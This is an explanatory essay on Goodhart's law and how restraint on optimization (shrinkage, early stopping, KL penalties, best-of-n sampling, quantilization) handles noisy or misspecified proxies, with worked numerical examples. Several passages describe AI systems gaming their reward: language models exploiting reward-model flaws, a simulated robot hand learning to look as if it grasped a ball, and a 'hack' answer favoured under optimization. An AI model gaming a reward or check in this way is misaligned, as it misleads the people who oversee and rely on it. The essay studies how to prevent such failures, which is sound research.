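# Which Goodhart failures can restraint on optimization repair?

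## What are Goodhart failures, and what counts as restraint?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistic tends to become unreliable once people use it to control outcomes. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who was a monetary adviser at the Bank of England in the 1970s. Economists, policy analysts and machine-learning researchers now mostly use Marilyn Strathern's short version from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

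Every instance of Goodhart's law involves two quantities. The goal, V, is what someone wants, and usually nobody can measure it at scale. The proxy, U, is something measurable that people push up instead, as a school might push up exam scores because it cannot observe learning directly. Optimization pressure is how hard they push. An employer who hires the top scorer out of five thousand applicants applies more pressure than one who hires the top scorer out of five.

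One family of remedies is to optimize the proxy less strongly. Statisticians developed most of these methods to deal with noise in data. Whether they help with other problems depends on why the proxy fails.

### Where the law comes from

In the early 1970s, many central banks set targets for the growth of the money supply because they could not control inflation directly. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the measures chosen as targets were the worst affected. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". His first-person account, reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" with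 no deeper analysis behind it.

The British case shows how such a collapse can happen. Goodhart (2014) recalls in *Competition and Credit Control* that a cartel of the big banks fixed the interest rates on both loans and deposits until 1971. The gap between the two rates was constant in all the data, so economists left it out of their equations. Then a reform abolished the cartel. Banks competed for deposits, and the gap narrowed and at times turned negative, so a company could make money by borrowing from one bank and depositing the loan in another. Over one half-year in 1973, the broad money supply grew at an annual rate of almost 30%, and more than a quarter of that growth was above the forecast. Goodhart still thinks much of it was artificial and meant little for the real economy. The Bank of England's main tool for restricting banks' funds made matters worse by narrowing the gap further.

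### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in his 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave them more formal definitions. In its basic model, a "regulator" cares about V but sees only U, so it admits only states of the world in which U exceeds some threshold. Picking basketball players by height can illustrate all four mechanisms.

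Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus an unrelated error, U = V + X. Selecting for high U selects partly for high V and partly for high X, so the chosen option will on average be worse than its score. For example, height helps in basketball, but when Garrabrant wrote, the best player was 6′3″ (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not have been as good. Other things being equal, the taller recruit is still the better bet, but he won't be as good as his height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of failure unavoidable, since it arises whenever a measure is inexact.

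Extremal failure happens when selection reaches cases unlike those in which anyone checked the link between proxy and goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8′11″ (2.72 m), owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to this kind of failure. The formula linking proxy to goal may be too simple, such as a straight line that works for ordinary basketball players because the true relationship curves only slightly in that range. Or a different process may take over beyond some boundary, as it did in Wadlow's body. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand.

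With ordinary noise, a higher proxy score still means more of the goal on average, but at the extremes it can mean less. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this difference to diagnose failures in reward models, which are trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate it, and optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models' scores. If the gold score and the proxy's noise are independent and normally distributed, the gold score has to keep rising with the proxy score. In the experiments it rose and then fell, so such noise could not fully explain the result, and they attributed most of the fall to extremal failure.

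Causal failure requires somebody to act on the proxy rather than only select by it. A coach who gives the team high-heeled shoes makes the players taller but no more skilled. In Garrabrant's own example, height is the goal, and a person who wants to be taller takes up basketball after noticing that good players are tall. He suggests asking what would have happened under selection. If the coach had recruited people who were already that tall, the original correlation between height and skill would have held. Manheim and Garrabrant list three places where an intervention can break the link between the proxy U and the goal V: a common cause of both, an intermediate step between them, or U itself, as when a teacher rewrites the grades. Giving out the shoes is also an intervention on U.

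Adversarial failure requires a second agent. For example, recruits exaggerate their height when they know that scouts want it. More generally, the second agent has a different aim W, which competes with V for the same resources. When it learns that someone is selecting on U, it arranges for high values of U to coincide with W. Sometimes the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. In the standard story, which may be apocryphal, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

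Real cases often combine more than one kind of Goodhart failure. In the British money episode, the gap between interest rates moved outside the range in the data, which is an extremal failure. Companies borrowed money to deposit it, which raised the money supply without a matching rise in spending, a causal failure. The companies did this for profit and had no interest in whether the Bank's statistics stayed meaningful.

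*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a class, because it covers many different ways a delegate's incentives can go wrong. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent kinds, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This concedes much of the objection, because it makes "adversarial" a label for who produced the failure rather than for its statistical form. The label still matters when the remedy is restraint, because an agent, unlike noise, can adapt to a restrained optimizer. The same critic would also drop regressional failure from Goodhart's law, because the proxy is no worse a measure at the top of its range than in the middle. This seems right as a reading of Goodhart's wording, but the comparison still has to include regressional failure, because most forms of restraint were built to deal with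 noise.

Extremal and adversarial failures are hardest to tell apart when an AI system exploits a flaw in its own reward model. Suppose that longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data, so it learned to score length highly. Training a language model against that score may push its answers to lengths at which adding more no longer helps anyone. Nobody planted the flaw, even though the result looks like gaming. Gao and colleagues class such cases as extremal, and that is the better label unless a second agent shaped the flaw, for instance by tampering with the training examples. They reserve "adversarial" for a system that actively manipulates the proxy, which they judged to be beyond the models they had in 2022. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), which still cites the four kinds of Goodhart failure, likewise treats the gap between proxy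 and goal as a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends.

### Forms of restraint

Restraint is any method that deliberately stops short of maximizing the proxy. In several of the methods below, a policy is the rule or probability distribution a system uses to choose its outputs, and a baseline policy is the trusted or pre-existing behaviour it starts from.

- Shrinkage pulls an estimate towards an average before anyone acts on it. When goal and noise are independent and normal, the right amount to keep of any above-average score is the fraction Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), where Var is the variance. If skill and luck vary equally in a trial game, a recruit who scores 20 points above the mean is probably about 10 points above it in skill.
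- A coefficient penalty works on the formula that produces the estimate. The fitting procedure minimizes prediction error plus a charge for large coefficients, often the sum of their squares, so a feature gets a heavy weight only if it improves the predictions enough to cover the charge.
- Early stopping ends training before the proxy reaches its maximum. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule that prevented the goal from declining in every simulated environment, at the price of 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.
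- A KL penalty charges a system for moving away from its baseline policy. KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become, and its unit is the nat. In the notation of *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), training maximizes E[U(π)] − β·D_KL(π, π₀), where π is the new policy, π₀ the baseline and β the price per nat.
- Searching fewer candidates limits how many options the proxy gets to rank. In best-of-n sampling a system generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which moves it log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the baseline. That is about 1.4 nats for ten candidates and 5.9 for a thousand.
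- Sampling from the top fraction, or quantilization, ranks the baseline's outputs by proxy score and picks at random among, say, the best tenth. No output can then become more than ten times as likely as it was under the baseline.

Shrinkage and coefficient penalties change the proxy itself, and the corrected proxy can then be maximized without restraint. The remaining methods leave the proxy alone and limit the optimizer, and they overlap despite their different names. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping would, because the score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare optimization pressure across methods. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, produced a far larger KL divergence than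 best-of-n sampling did for a similar amount of optimization, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while keeping KL divergence low.

Many sensible responses to Goodhart's law don't involve restraint, such as collecting more data, building a better proxy, checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it, or hiding the metric from the people it ranks. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends regularization and quantilization against extremal failure. When the only problem is noise, it still recommends taking the option with the highest proxy value, and against adversaries it tentatively suggests secrecy.

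### Two sources of error

Much of the disagreement over restraint is about where the proxy's error comes from. Estimation error comes from limited or noisy data and shrinks as the data grow. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that point, models of every size improved with more data, and the optimized outputs got better gold scores. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but training once on four times as many helped substantially. Overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of its sample, is also a form of estimation error. Here the proxy is the score on a finite sample, and the goal is performance on cases outside it.

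Misspecification error remains even with unlimited data, because the proxy measures the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More ratings from people watching the same misleading view would not have helped. Gao and colleagues' own experiments exclude this error because the gold model's score is the goal. A network can also be too small to represent the goal, however many examples it is trained on. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that such experiments usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

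*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "reward misspecification" more broadly, for any proxy that ranks outputs differently from the true objective, including a reward model trained on too little data. The narrower sense is more useful for judging restraint because it excludes errors that more data can fix.

Estimation error is also only one source of regressional failure. A scout who watches a recruit for ten minutes gets a noisy score because of too little data, and most of that noise would average out over a hundred games. Judging recruits by height is regressional too, but the problem isn't a shortage of data, since height would remain an imperfect guide to skill even if the scout measured every adult on earth.

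### What "repair" can mean

A claim that restraint "works" against a Goodhart failure can mean three different things, which the best-of-n experiments illustrate. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed the curve R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the baseline and α and β are fitted constants. The score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls. At d = α/β the whole gain is gone, and beyond that the system scores lower than it did before optimization.

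Removing the error means changing the curve so that the value the proxy predicts matches the goal's actual value and the downturn disappears. A scout does this for noise when he discounts a lucky trial game by the right amount. Limiting the damage leaves the error in place but guarantees that the loss stays below some bound however long the optimizer runs. A team could do this by never recruiting anyone taller than the players it has data on. Delaying the damage means moving along the same curve more slowly. A team that raises its minimum height by an inch a season will have some good years but will still end up with Wadlow.

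Which of these a method achieves can depend on the circumstances. Early stopping limits the damage if training ends there, but only delays it by a year if someone resumes training a year later with the same proxy.

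## Why does restraint reduce error from noise, and when does it not?

Noise causes errors both in fitting a rule and in choosing an option. A basketball club fits a rule when it uses past seasons to estimate how many points an extra inch of height is worth, and it chooses when it signs the recruit who scores highest. A little restraint almost always reduces error in fitting, but it often does harm in choosing, because the option with the highest noisy score is usually still the best bet.

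### Fitting a rule to noisy data

Suppose a feature's true effect is θ, and the data yield an estimate that is right on average but carries random noise with variance σ². Multiplying that estimate by a factor c between 0 and 1 gives an expected squared error of

(1 − c)²θ² + c²σ².

The term (1 − c)²θ² is the squared bias, because the shrunken estimate falls short of θ by (1 − c)θ on average. The term c²σ² is the remaining variance. Lowering c slightly from 1 removes some variance but adds hardly any squared bias, because 1 − c is small and its square is much smaller. The expected squared error is lowest where its derivative is zero, at c = θ²/(θ² + σ²). If θ and σ both equal 1, the best factor is 1/2, and the expected squared error falls from 1 to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, even though the estimate is now biased.

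The best factor depends on θ, which is unknown. If θ is 3 and σ is 1, the best factor is 0.9, and halving the estimate gives an expected squared error of 2.5, compared with 1 for leaving it alone. Shrinkage beats the raw estimate only while c stays above (θ² − σ²)/(θ² + σ²), which is 0.8 here. The best factor also changes with the amount of data. Four times as many observations cut σ² to a quarter, which moves the best factor from 1/2 to 0.8 when θ is 1. Restraint against estimation error should therefore relax as data accumulate.

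Real rules have many coefficients, and the data determine some of them much better than others. If tall recruits nearly always have long arms, past seasons provide plenty of evidence about large players but very little about how longer arms affect a player of a given height. Statisticians split the rule into separate directions, each a combination of features, and give each direction a number s that measures how much the data vary along it. The noise in an ordinary estimate along a direction is proportional to 1/s.

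Ridge regression penalizes coefficients by α times the sum of their squares, which multiplies the ordinary estimate in each direction by s/(s + α). Early stopping has a similar effect. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts with every coefficient at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the prediction error. If the step size η is small enough, each step closes a fraction ηs of the remaining gap to the ordinary estimate in each direction, so after t steps the coefficient has reached 1 − (1 − ηs)^t of that estimate.

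A ridge penalty of 0.1 keeps 91% of the estimate in a well-determined direction with s = 1 and 9% in a poorly determined direction with s = 0.01. Early stopping after a hundred steps of size 0.1 keeps more than 99.9% and about 10%, respectively. Both methods suppress the direction in which the estimate is mostly noise, but early stopping leaves the estimate in the well-determined direction almost unchanged.

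Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that the expected squared error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge when gradient descent takes infinitely small steps and total training time is matched to 1/α, as in the example above. They also showed that the coefficients at every step of ordinary gradient descent exactly solve some penalized problem, in which the penalty falls most heavily on directions with small s and fades as training goes on. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) recovered such a penalty from a run stopped at step 500, and solving the penalized problem reproduced the early-stopped coefficients.

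Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, found that early stopping has an advantage over ridge. With comparable settings, its excess error stays within a constant factor of ridge's, while ridge can be far worse on some problems even with the best possible penalty. Early stopping also resembles penalties other than ridge's penalty on squared coefficients. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) connects a wider family of training methods to penalties built on Bregman divergences, a class of distance-like measures that includes KL divergence. This fits the similarity that Gao and colleagues saw between a KL penalty and early stopping, although they studied language models, which are very different from linear regression.

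The comparisons by Ali and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues assume that the data come from a linear rule plus noise that averages out to zero. Under that assumption, all the error is estimation error. Neither ridge nor early stopping is especially effective against misspecification, because s measures how much evidence there is about a direction, not whether that evidence is misleading. Suppose human raters consistently overrate long answers, and the training data contain answers of every length. The direction for length then has a large s, so both methods keep almost all of the mistaken weight on length.

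### Choosing when every score is equally noisy

Now suppose the club already has its scores and only has to pick a recruit. Let skill V and noise X be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score U = V + X has variance 2, and a recruit's expected skill is half their score. The highest of 100 scores averages 3.55, so the recruit who earned it has an expected skill of 1.77. If the club scores only ten recruits, the top score averages 2.18 and the expected skill is 1.09.

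Scoring ten recruits instead of a hundred narrows the gap between score and skill from 1.77 to 1.09. A club that judged its methods by this gap would prefer to score ten, and it would end up with worse players. Quantilization also loses value, since picking at random among the ten highest scorers out of the hundred gives an expected skill of about 1.2.

Shrinkage avoids this damage because it halves every score, which corrects the club's expectations without changing the ranking. This is why *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises taking the top score, but that advice depends on the shape of the noise. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens) describes a model in which performance is skill plus noise, and the average skill of the survivors first rises and then falls as selection continues. Heavy-tailed noise, which frequently produces huge errors, can cause this pattern.

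### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this gap between the winning estimate and the truth the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It arises even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let k be the chosen option and m the truly best option. The estimate for k is at least as high as the estimate for m, because k was chosen for having the highest estimate. The true value of k is no higher than that of m. So the overestimate for k is at least as large as the overestimate for m, which averages zero. If there is any chance of picking the wrong option, the average overestimate for k is positive.

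If three options are all worth zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty options it averages about 2. The curse weakens when the options really differ, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler's paper first reported. Their 2007 correction fixed an error in the simulation. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported, and the chooser still finds the best option 73% of the time.

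So an optimizer can choose well even when its estimates are inflated. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is an overoptimistic valuation and doesn't imply a bad decision. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make the distinction precise for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the winner. They define regret as the value of the truly best version minus the value of the one launched, so it depends only on which version the company picks, not on the size of the estimate. In their simulations, picking the version with the highest uncorrected average gave the lowest regret whenever the versions really differed.

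Correcting an estimate can make the decision worse. A company can get an unbiased estimate by choosing the winner with one part of the data and measuring it with the other, but it then chooses with less evidence. Berman and colleagues point out that correcting for bias often makes an estimate more variable, so a company may no longer be confident that a better version beats the existing one, and may fail to launch it.

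The size of the estimate does matter when someone has to compare the winner with something whose value is already known. If signing any recruit costs the equivalent of 2.5 points of skill, the recruit with the top score of 3.55 seems worth signing, but an expected skill of 1.77 makes signing them a loss. Shrinkage keeps the recruits in the same order but changes the decision to signing nobody.

Auctions are the extreme case, because bidders who take their own estimates at face value may pay the whole inflated amount. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million, according to a review that *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites. The same review reports that winning bids averaged $10.01 in classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four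 made some profit. Bidding below one's estimate is a form of restraint, and it helps here because the estimate sets the price as well as the ranking.

### Choosing when some scores are noisier than others

Shrinkage can also change which option ranks first if the scores differ in reliability. Suppose skill again has mean 0 and variance 1. One recruit scores 1.5 on a careful assessment with noise variance 0.25, and another scores 2.0 on a hasty one with noise variance 3. The shrinkage factor for the careful score is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the first recruit's expected skill is 1.2. The factor for the hasty score is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, so the second recruit's expected skill is 0.5. The first recruit is the better choice despite the lower score, and the second would have needed a score of 4.8 to match.

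A comment on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gives a similar example. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each box's label shows the number of coins plus an error from a pair of dice. One box is labeled 50, with no error. The other nine have errors of up to 19 coins either way, and their labels range from 36 to 60. The box labeled 60 looks best, but each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins.

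Smith and Winkler recommend a general version of this calculation. The decision-maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the true values before any scores come in. Bayes' rule combines the prior with each score, giving more weight to scores with less noise, to produce each option's posterior mean, which is its expected true value given everything observed. The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest posterior mean. If the prior and the noise model are right, the average disappointment is zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that the choices are then also at least as good on average as those from the raw scores, because this procedure always picks the option with the highest expected true value.

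Shrinking scores also changes who gets admitted. *Decision System Engineering* notes that a fixed bar on raw scores admits too many people from whichever group has the noisier scores, and that those it admits from that group are less skilled on average. Suppose two groups have the same distribution of skill, their noise variances are the 0.25 and 3 from the example, and the bar is at 2. About 4% of the carefully assessed group pass, with an average skill of 1.96. About 16% of the hastily assessed group pass, with an average skill of 0.76. An evaluator who shrinks the scores and admits anyone with an expected skill above 1 reverses the imbalance, admitting 13% of the carefully assessed group and 2% of the other. That is the right use of the available scores, but it turns away many skilled people because they were assessed hastily, a problem that shrinkage can't fix but better assessments would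 reduce.

With many comparable options, the scores can supply much of the prior. If the scores have a variance of 2 and repeat measurements show a noise variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. Hierarchical models do this systematically by estimating the spread of true values together with the values themselves. Gelman notes that he reached this remedy independently of Smith and Winkler, in a paper he co-wrote the year after theirs.

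### Does an agent with calibrated beliefs need further restraint?

An agent is calibrated if its estimates are right on average at every level, so that the options it values at 1.2 are worth 1.2 on average. Such an agent gains nothing from further restraint, because it has already shrunk every score by the right amount and its highest estimate belongs to the best available choice. If it picks at random from the top tenth or stops searching early, it will sometimes take an option that it correctly believes to be worse. The argument also extends beyond noise, since an agent with correct beliefs about what happens at extremes and what adversaries would do could maximize expected value there too.

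Abram Demski had claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional failure, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He objected that Bayes' rule guarantees calibration only for an agent whose prior is right, or at least includes the truth among its hypotheses. An agent with a bad prior can keep overestimating its favourite options even if it applies the rule correctly. Learning from past errors can fix this in common cases, because an agent that has seen many estimates of a certain size turn out too high can discount similar ones. It can't do this for extreme values it has rarely or never seen.

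Suppose the club choosing between the two recruits believes that skill has a variance of 10, when it is really 1. This prior is too flat, so very high and very low skill seem far more common than they are. The careful score of 1.5 now shrinks only to 1.46, and the hasty 2.0 to 1.54, so the club signs the hastily assessed recruit, whose expected skill is really 0.5. Tossing a coin between the two would have given an expected skill of 0.85. With the right prior, though, the club would have chosen the better recruit, whose expected skill is 1.2, and a coin toss would have lowered that by 0.35. Restraint can therefore protect the club against a bad prior, but it lowers the expected skill of the recruit when the prior is sound.

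A Bayesian can answer that the prior should include any doubts about it. If the club gives even odds to the two possible variances after seeing the scores, its estimates are about 1.33 for the careful assessment and 1.02 for the hasty one, so it picks the right recruit without tossing anything. If the variance turns out to be 10, the club loses only 0.08. When people can list how their beliefs might be wrong, accounting for each possibility works better than blunt restraint.

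Errors the club doesn't know about are harder to correct for. Suppose it thinks all its assessments have a noise variance of 0.25, but half of them have a noise variance of 15, and it can't tell which. The club expects a recruit who scores 4 to have a skill of 3.2. The expected skill is actually 0.28, because almost all scores that high come from the noisier assessments. A recruit who scores 2 has an expected skill of 0.79. The top scorer among a hundred recruits has an average skill of about 0.56, so the club would do better to pass over everyone who scores above 2, even though it wouldn't know why.

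But the form of restraint matters. If the club scores ten recruits instead of a hundred and still takes the top one, the expected skill falls to about 0.47, because the winner still probably had a bad assessment and the club has fewer people to choose from. The cap works because it happens to exclude the scores that the hidden flaw has distorted.

Demski also worries about agents that are unsure what the goal is. Such an agent might assign probabilities to several candidate goals and maximize their weighted average. Demski points out that the average of several slightly wrong proxies is another slightly wrong proxy, and that hard optimization may sacrifice the true goal for gains on the others. In the worst case, the true goal needs more than half the weight to be guaranteed any influence on what the agent does. Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticizing, replied that this holds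 only if value rises roughly in line with resources. If value under the true goal falls steeply whenever something essential runs out, even a modest weight will usually protect it.

Armstrong's reply seems right but incomplete, because it depends on the agent knowing which losses are steep, and a wrong prior may lack that information too. Demski prefers methods like quantilization, in which greater certainty about the goal justifies harder optimization, though he doesn't present quantilization as a full solution. Its appeal is that an agent can limit how hard it optimizes without first describing every way it might be wrong.

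## Does restraint help when the proxy is pushed beyond the range where it was checked?

A limit on optimization can protect against flaws that nobody has listed, but only if the system stops while the proxy is still a useful guide to the goal. For a KL penalty, a simple formula gives that point. The point depends on how the proxy and the goal vary together, and this relationship can change as the system moves away from its baseline.

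### The covariance condition

Suppose a system draws an output z at random from a policy π, having started from a baseline π₀. Training with a KL penalty maximizes the expected proxy score minus β·D_KL(π, π₀). Let λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means less restraint, and define a reweighted baseline

π_λ(z) = π₀(z)·exp(λU(z)) / Z_λ,

where Z_λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β·log Z_λ − β·D_KL(π, π_λ). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_λ. So the best policy under the penalty is π_λ, the baseline reweighted by the exponential of the proxy score.

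The expected value of the goal under this policy is the sum of π₀·V·exp(λU) over all outputs, divided by the sum of π₀·exp(λU). Differentiating that ratio gives the rate at which the goal changes as restraint loosens:

dE_λ[V]/dλ = E_λ[UV] − E_λ[U]·E_λ[V] = Cov_λ(U, V).

The covariance is positive when outputs with above-average proxy scores also tend to be above average on the goal. The subscript means that this is the covariance among the outputs the system produces now, not among those of the baseline.

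A small step away from the baseline therefore helps exactly when the covariance at the baseline is positive. The goal keeps improving until the covariance falls to zero, and if the covariance is negative from then on, the best place to stop is where it reaches zero. If the covariance is already negative at the baseline, even gentle optimization makes the goal worse.

This also explains why ordinary noise causes no downturn. If U and V are jointly normal under the baseline, reweighting shifts their averages but leaves their variances and covariance unchanged, so V keeps rising as optimization continues. The gain in V is √2·ρ·σ_V·d, where ρ is the correlation, σ_V the standard deviation of V, and d the square root of the KL divergence. This matches the early, nearly straight part of the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted. The goal V can fall later only if the covariance changes sign, as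 it does in an extremal failure.

### A worked example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of such a change. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the goal V is the probability that an answer is acceptable. The proxy weights V at 60% and a spurious feature at 40%. The third answer scores very highly on the spurious feature.

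| Output | Baseline probability | Goal (V) | Proxy (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 (the hack) | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The worst answer has the highest proxy score, but the baseline rarely produces it. The correlation between proxy and goal under the baseline is 0.88, so the proxy would look good to anyone who checked it there. The reweighting formula gives the following results as restraint loosens.

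| λ | P(output 1) | P(output 2) | P(hack) | Expected U | Expected V | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.918 | 0.014 | 0.068 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.61 |
| 121 | 0.686 | 0.000 | 0.314 | 0.626 | 0.743 | 1.10 |
| 200 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

Expected quality peaks at a λ of about 29, where the system has made roughly three-quarters of the proxy gain available to it. Pursuing the remaining quarter lowers expected quality by more than it had risen.

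The covariance can be written as a sum over pairs of outputs. Each pair a and b contributes π(a)·π(b)·(U(a) − U(b))·(V(a) − V(b)), which is positive if the proxy ranks the pair correctly and large only if both outputs are common. At the baseline, outputs 1 and 2 contribute 0.0101, and the two pairs that include the hack together subtract only 0.0004. As λ rises, output 2 becomes rare, so ranking it correctly adds little. Near λ = 29, the small remaining benefit is offset by the harm from preferring the hack to output 1.

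The proxy's average accuracy doesn't determine where unrestrained optimization ends up. If the hack had scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, the proxy's baseline correlation with quality would barely change, but the system would end up always producing output 1, which has a quality of 0.9. The end result depends on how the proxy ranks the very top outputs, which ordinary checks on the baseline barely test.

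Searching fewer candidates works much the same way here. Picking the highest-scoring of four baseline answers gives an expected quality of 0.84, the maximum for best-of-n sampling. With 19 candidates, expected quality is slightly below the baseline, because about a third of sets that size contain the hack, which always gets the highest proxy score.

### Quantilization and the limit on harm

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization for cases where the objective omits something its designers care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market, whose objective includes no penalty for crashing the market.

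The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let c(z) be the harm that output z does, which may be zero but never negative. A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the baseline, so it produces each output with probability at most π₀(z)/q. Multiplying by c(z) and adding up over all outputs gives

E[c] under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · E[c] under the baseline.

If one baseline output in a million is disastrous, a system that samples from the top 1% of those outputs, as ranked by the proxy, produces a disaster at most once in ten thousand draws on average. This bound holds whatever form the harm takes and however the proxy misses it, so nobody needs to know either in advance.

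Among policies with this guarantee, quantilization also achieves the highest proxy score. To satisfy the bound for every c, a policy must not make any output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the baseline, since c could be zero for every other output. Quantilization maximizes the proxy score within that cap by raising the highest-scoring outputs to the full 1/q times their baseline probability until the probabilities add up to 1. Best-of-n sampling makes no output more than n times as likely, so it has the same kind of guarantee with n in place of 1/q, but it raises the proxy score less under the same cap. When no scores are tied, the best of a hundred candidates averages the 99.0th percentile of the baseline's scores, while a draw from the top 1% averages the 99.5th.

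In the three-output example, sampling from the top half gives an expected quality of 0.88, higher than the KL penalty achieves at any strength. The hack's probability only doubles, to 4%, while the KL penalty at its best setting more than triples it. Sampling from the top 2% always produces the hack. The bound still holds there but is useless, because 50 times a 2% risk is 100%.

So the guarantee depends on a baseline that rarely does serious harm and a q that isn't too small for the harms in question. It covers only one draw, and harm can add up over many. The cap also applies equally to good outputs. If one baseline output in a million solves a hard problem, a draw from the top 1% has at most a one in ten thousand chance of solving it, even if the proxy ranks that output first. Quantilization is therefore best suited to tasks that the baseline already performs well fairly often.

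### A guarantee from correlation

The quantilization bound uses no information about how good the proxy is. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses such information to prove a guarantee about the goal itself. It assumes that the proxy and the goal have a positive correlation r under the baseline, or equivalently a positive covariance. Its penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (π(z) − π₀(z))²/π₀(z) over all outputs z.

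Let u and v be the proxy and the goal after subtracting their baseline averages and dividing by their baseline standard deviations. For any policy that produces only outputs the baseline also produces at least occasionally, the theorem is

gain in v ≥ (1/r) · [gain in u − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

The proof uses the error e = u − r·v. Under the baseline, e has average zero and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Moving to the new policy changes the average error by the sum of (π − π₀)·e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of that sum is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). The sum also equals the gain in u minus r times the gain in v, and rearranging gives the bound.

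With r = 0.88 and λ = 29, the three-output example has a proxy gain of 0.95 standard deviations and a χ² of 0.94. The theorem guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.087, and it actually rises by 0.119. The guaranteed and actual gains both reach zero at λ = 121.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tightened this result by finding the worst goal consistent with a given correlation. Their lower bound on the gain in v is r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²), where g is the gain in u. In the example, it equals the actual gain of 0.119. Both bounds are positive for the same policies, those with a positive g and g² greater than (1 − r²)·χ², so the newer bound guarantees larger improvements but doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policies. It does change what a system should optimize, and in experiments across five environments,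 training against the worst-case goal gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

Chi-squared divergence grows far more than KL divergence when a policy makes rare outputs much more likely. If a policy raises the probability of one output from one in a million to one in ten and scales down the rest by the same factor, the KL divergence is only about 1.1 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000. A high enough proxy score may therefore outweigh the KL penalty for this change, which is a serious problem when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

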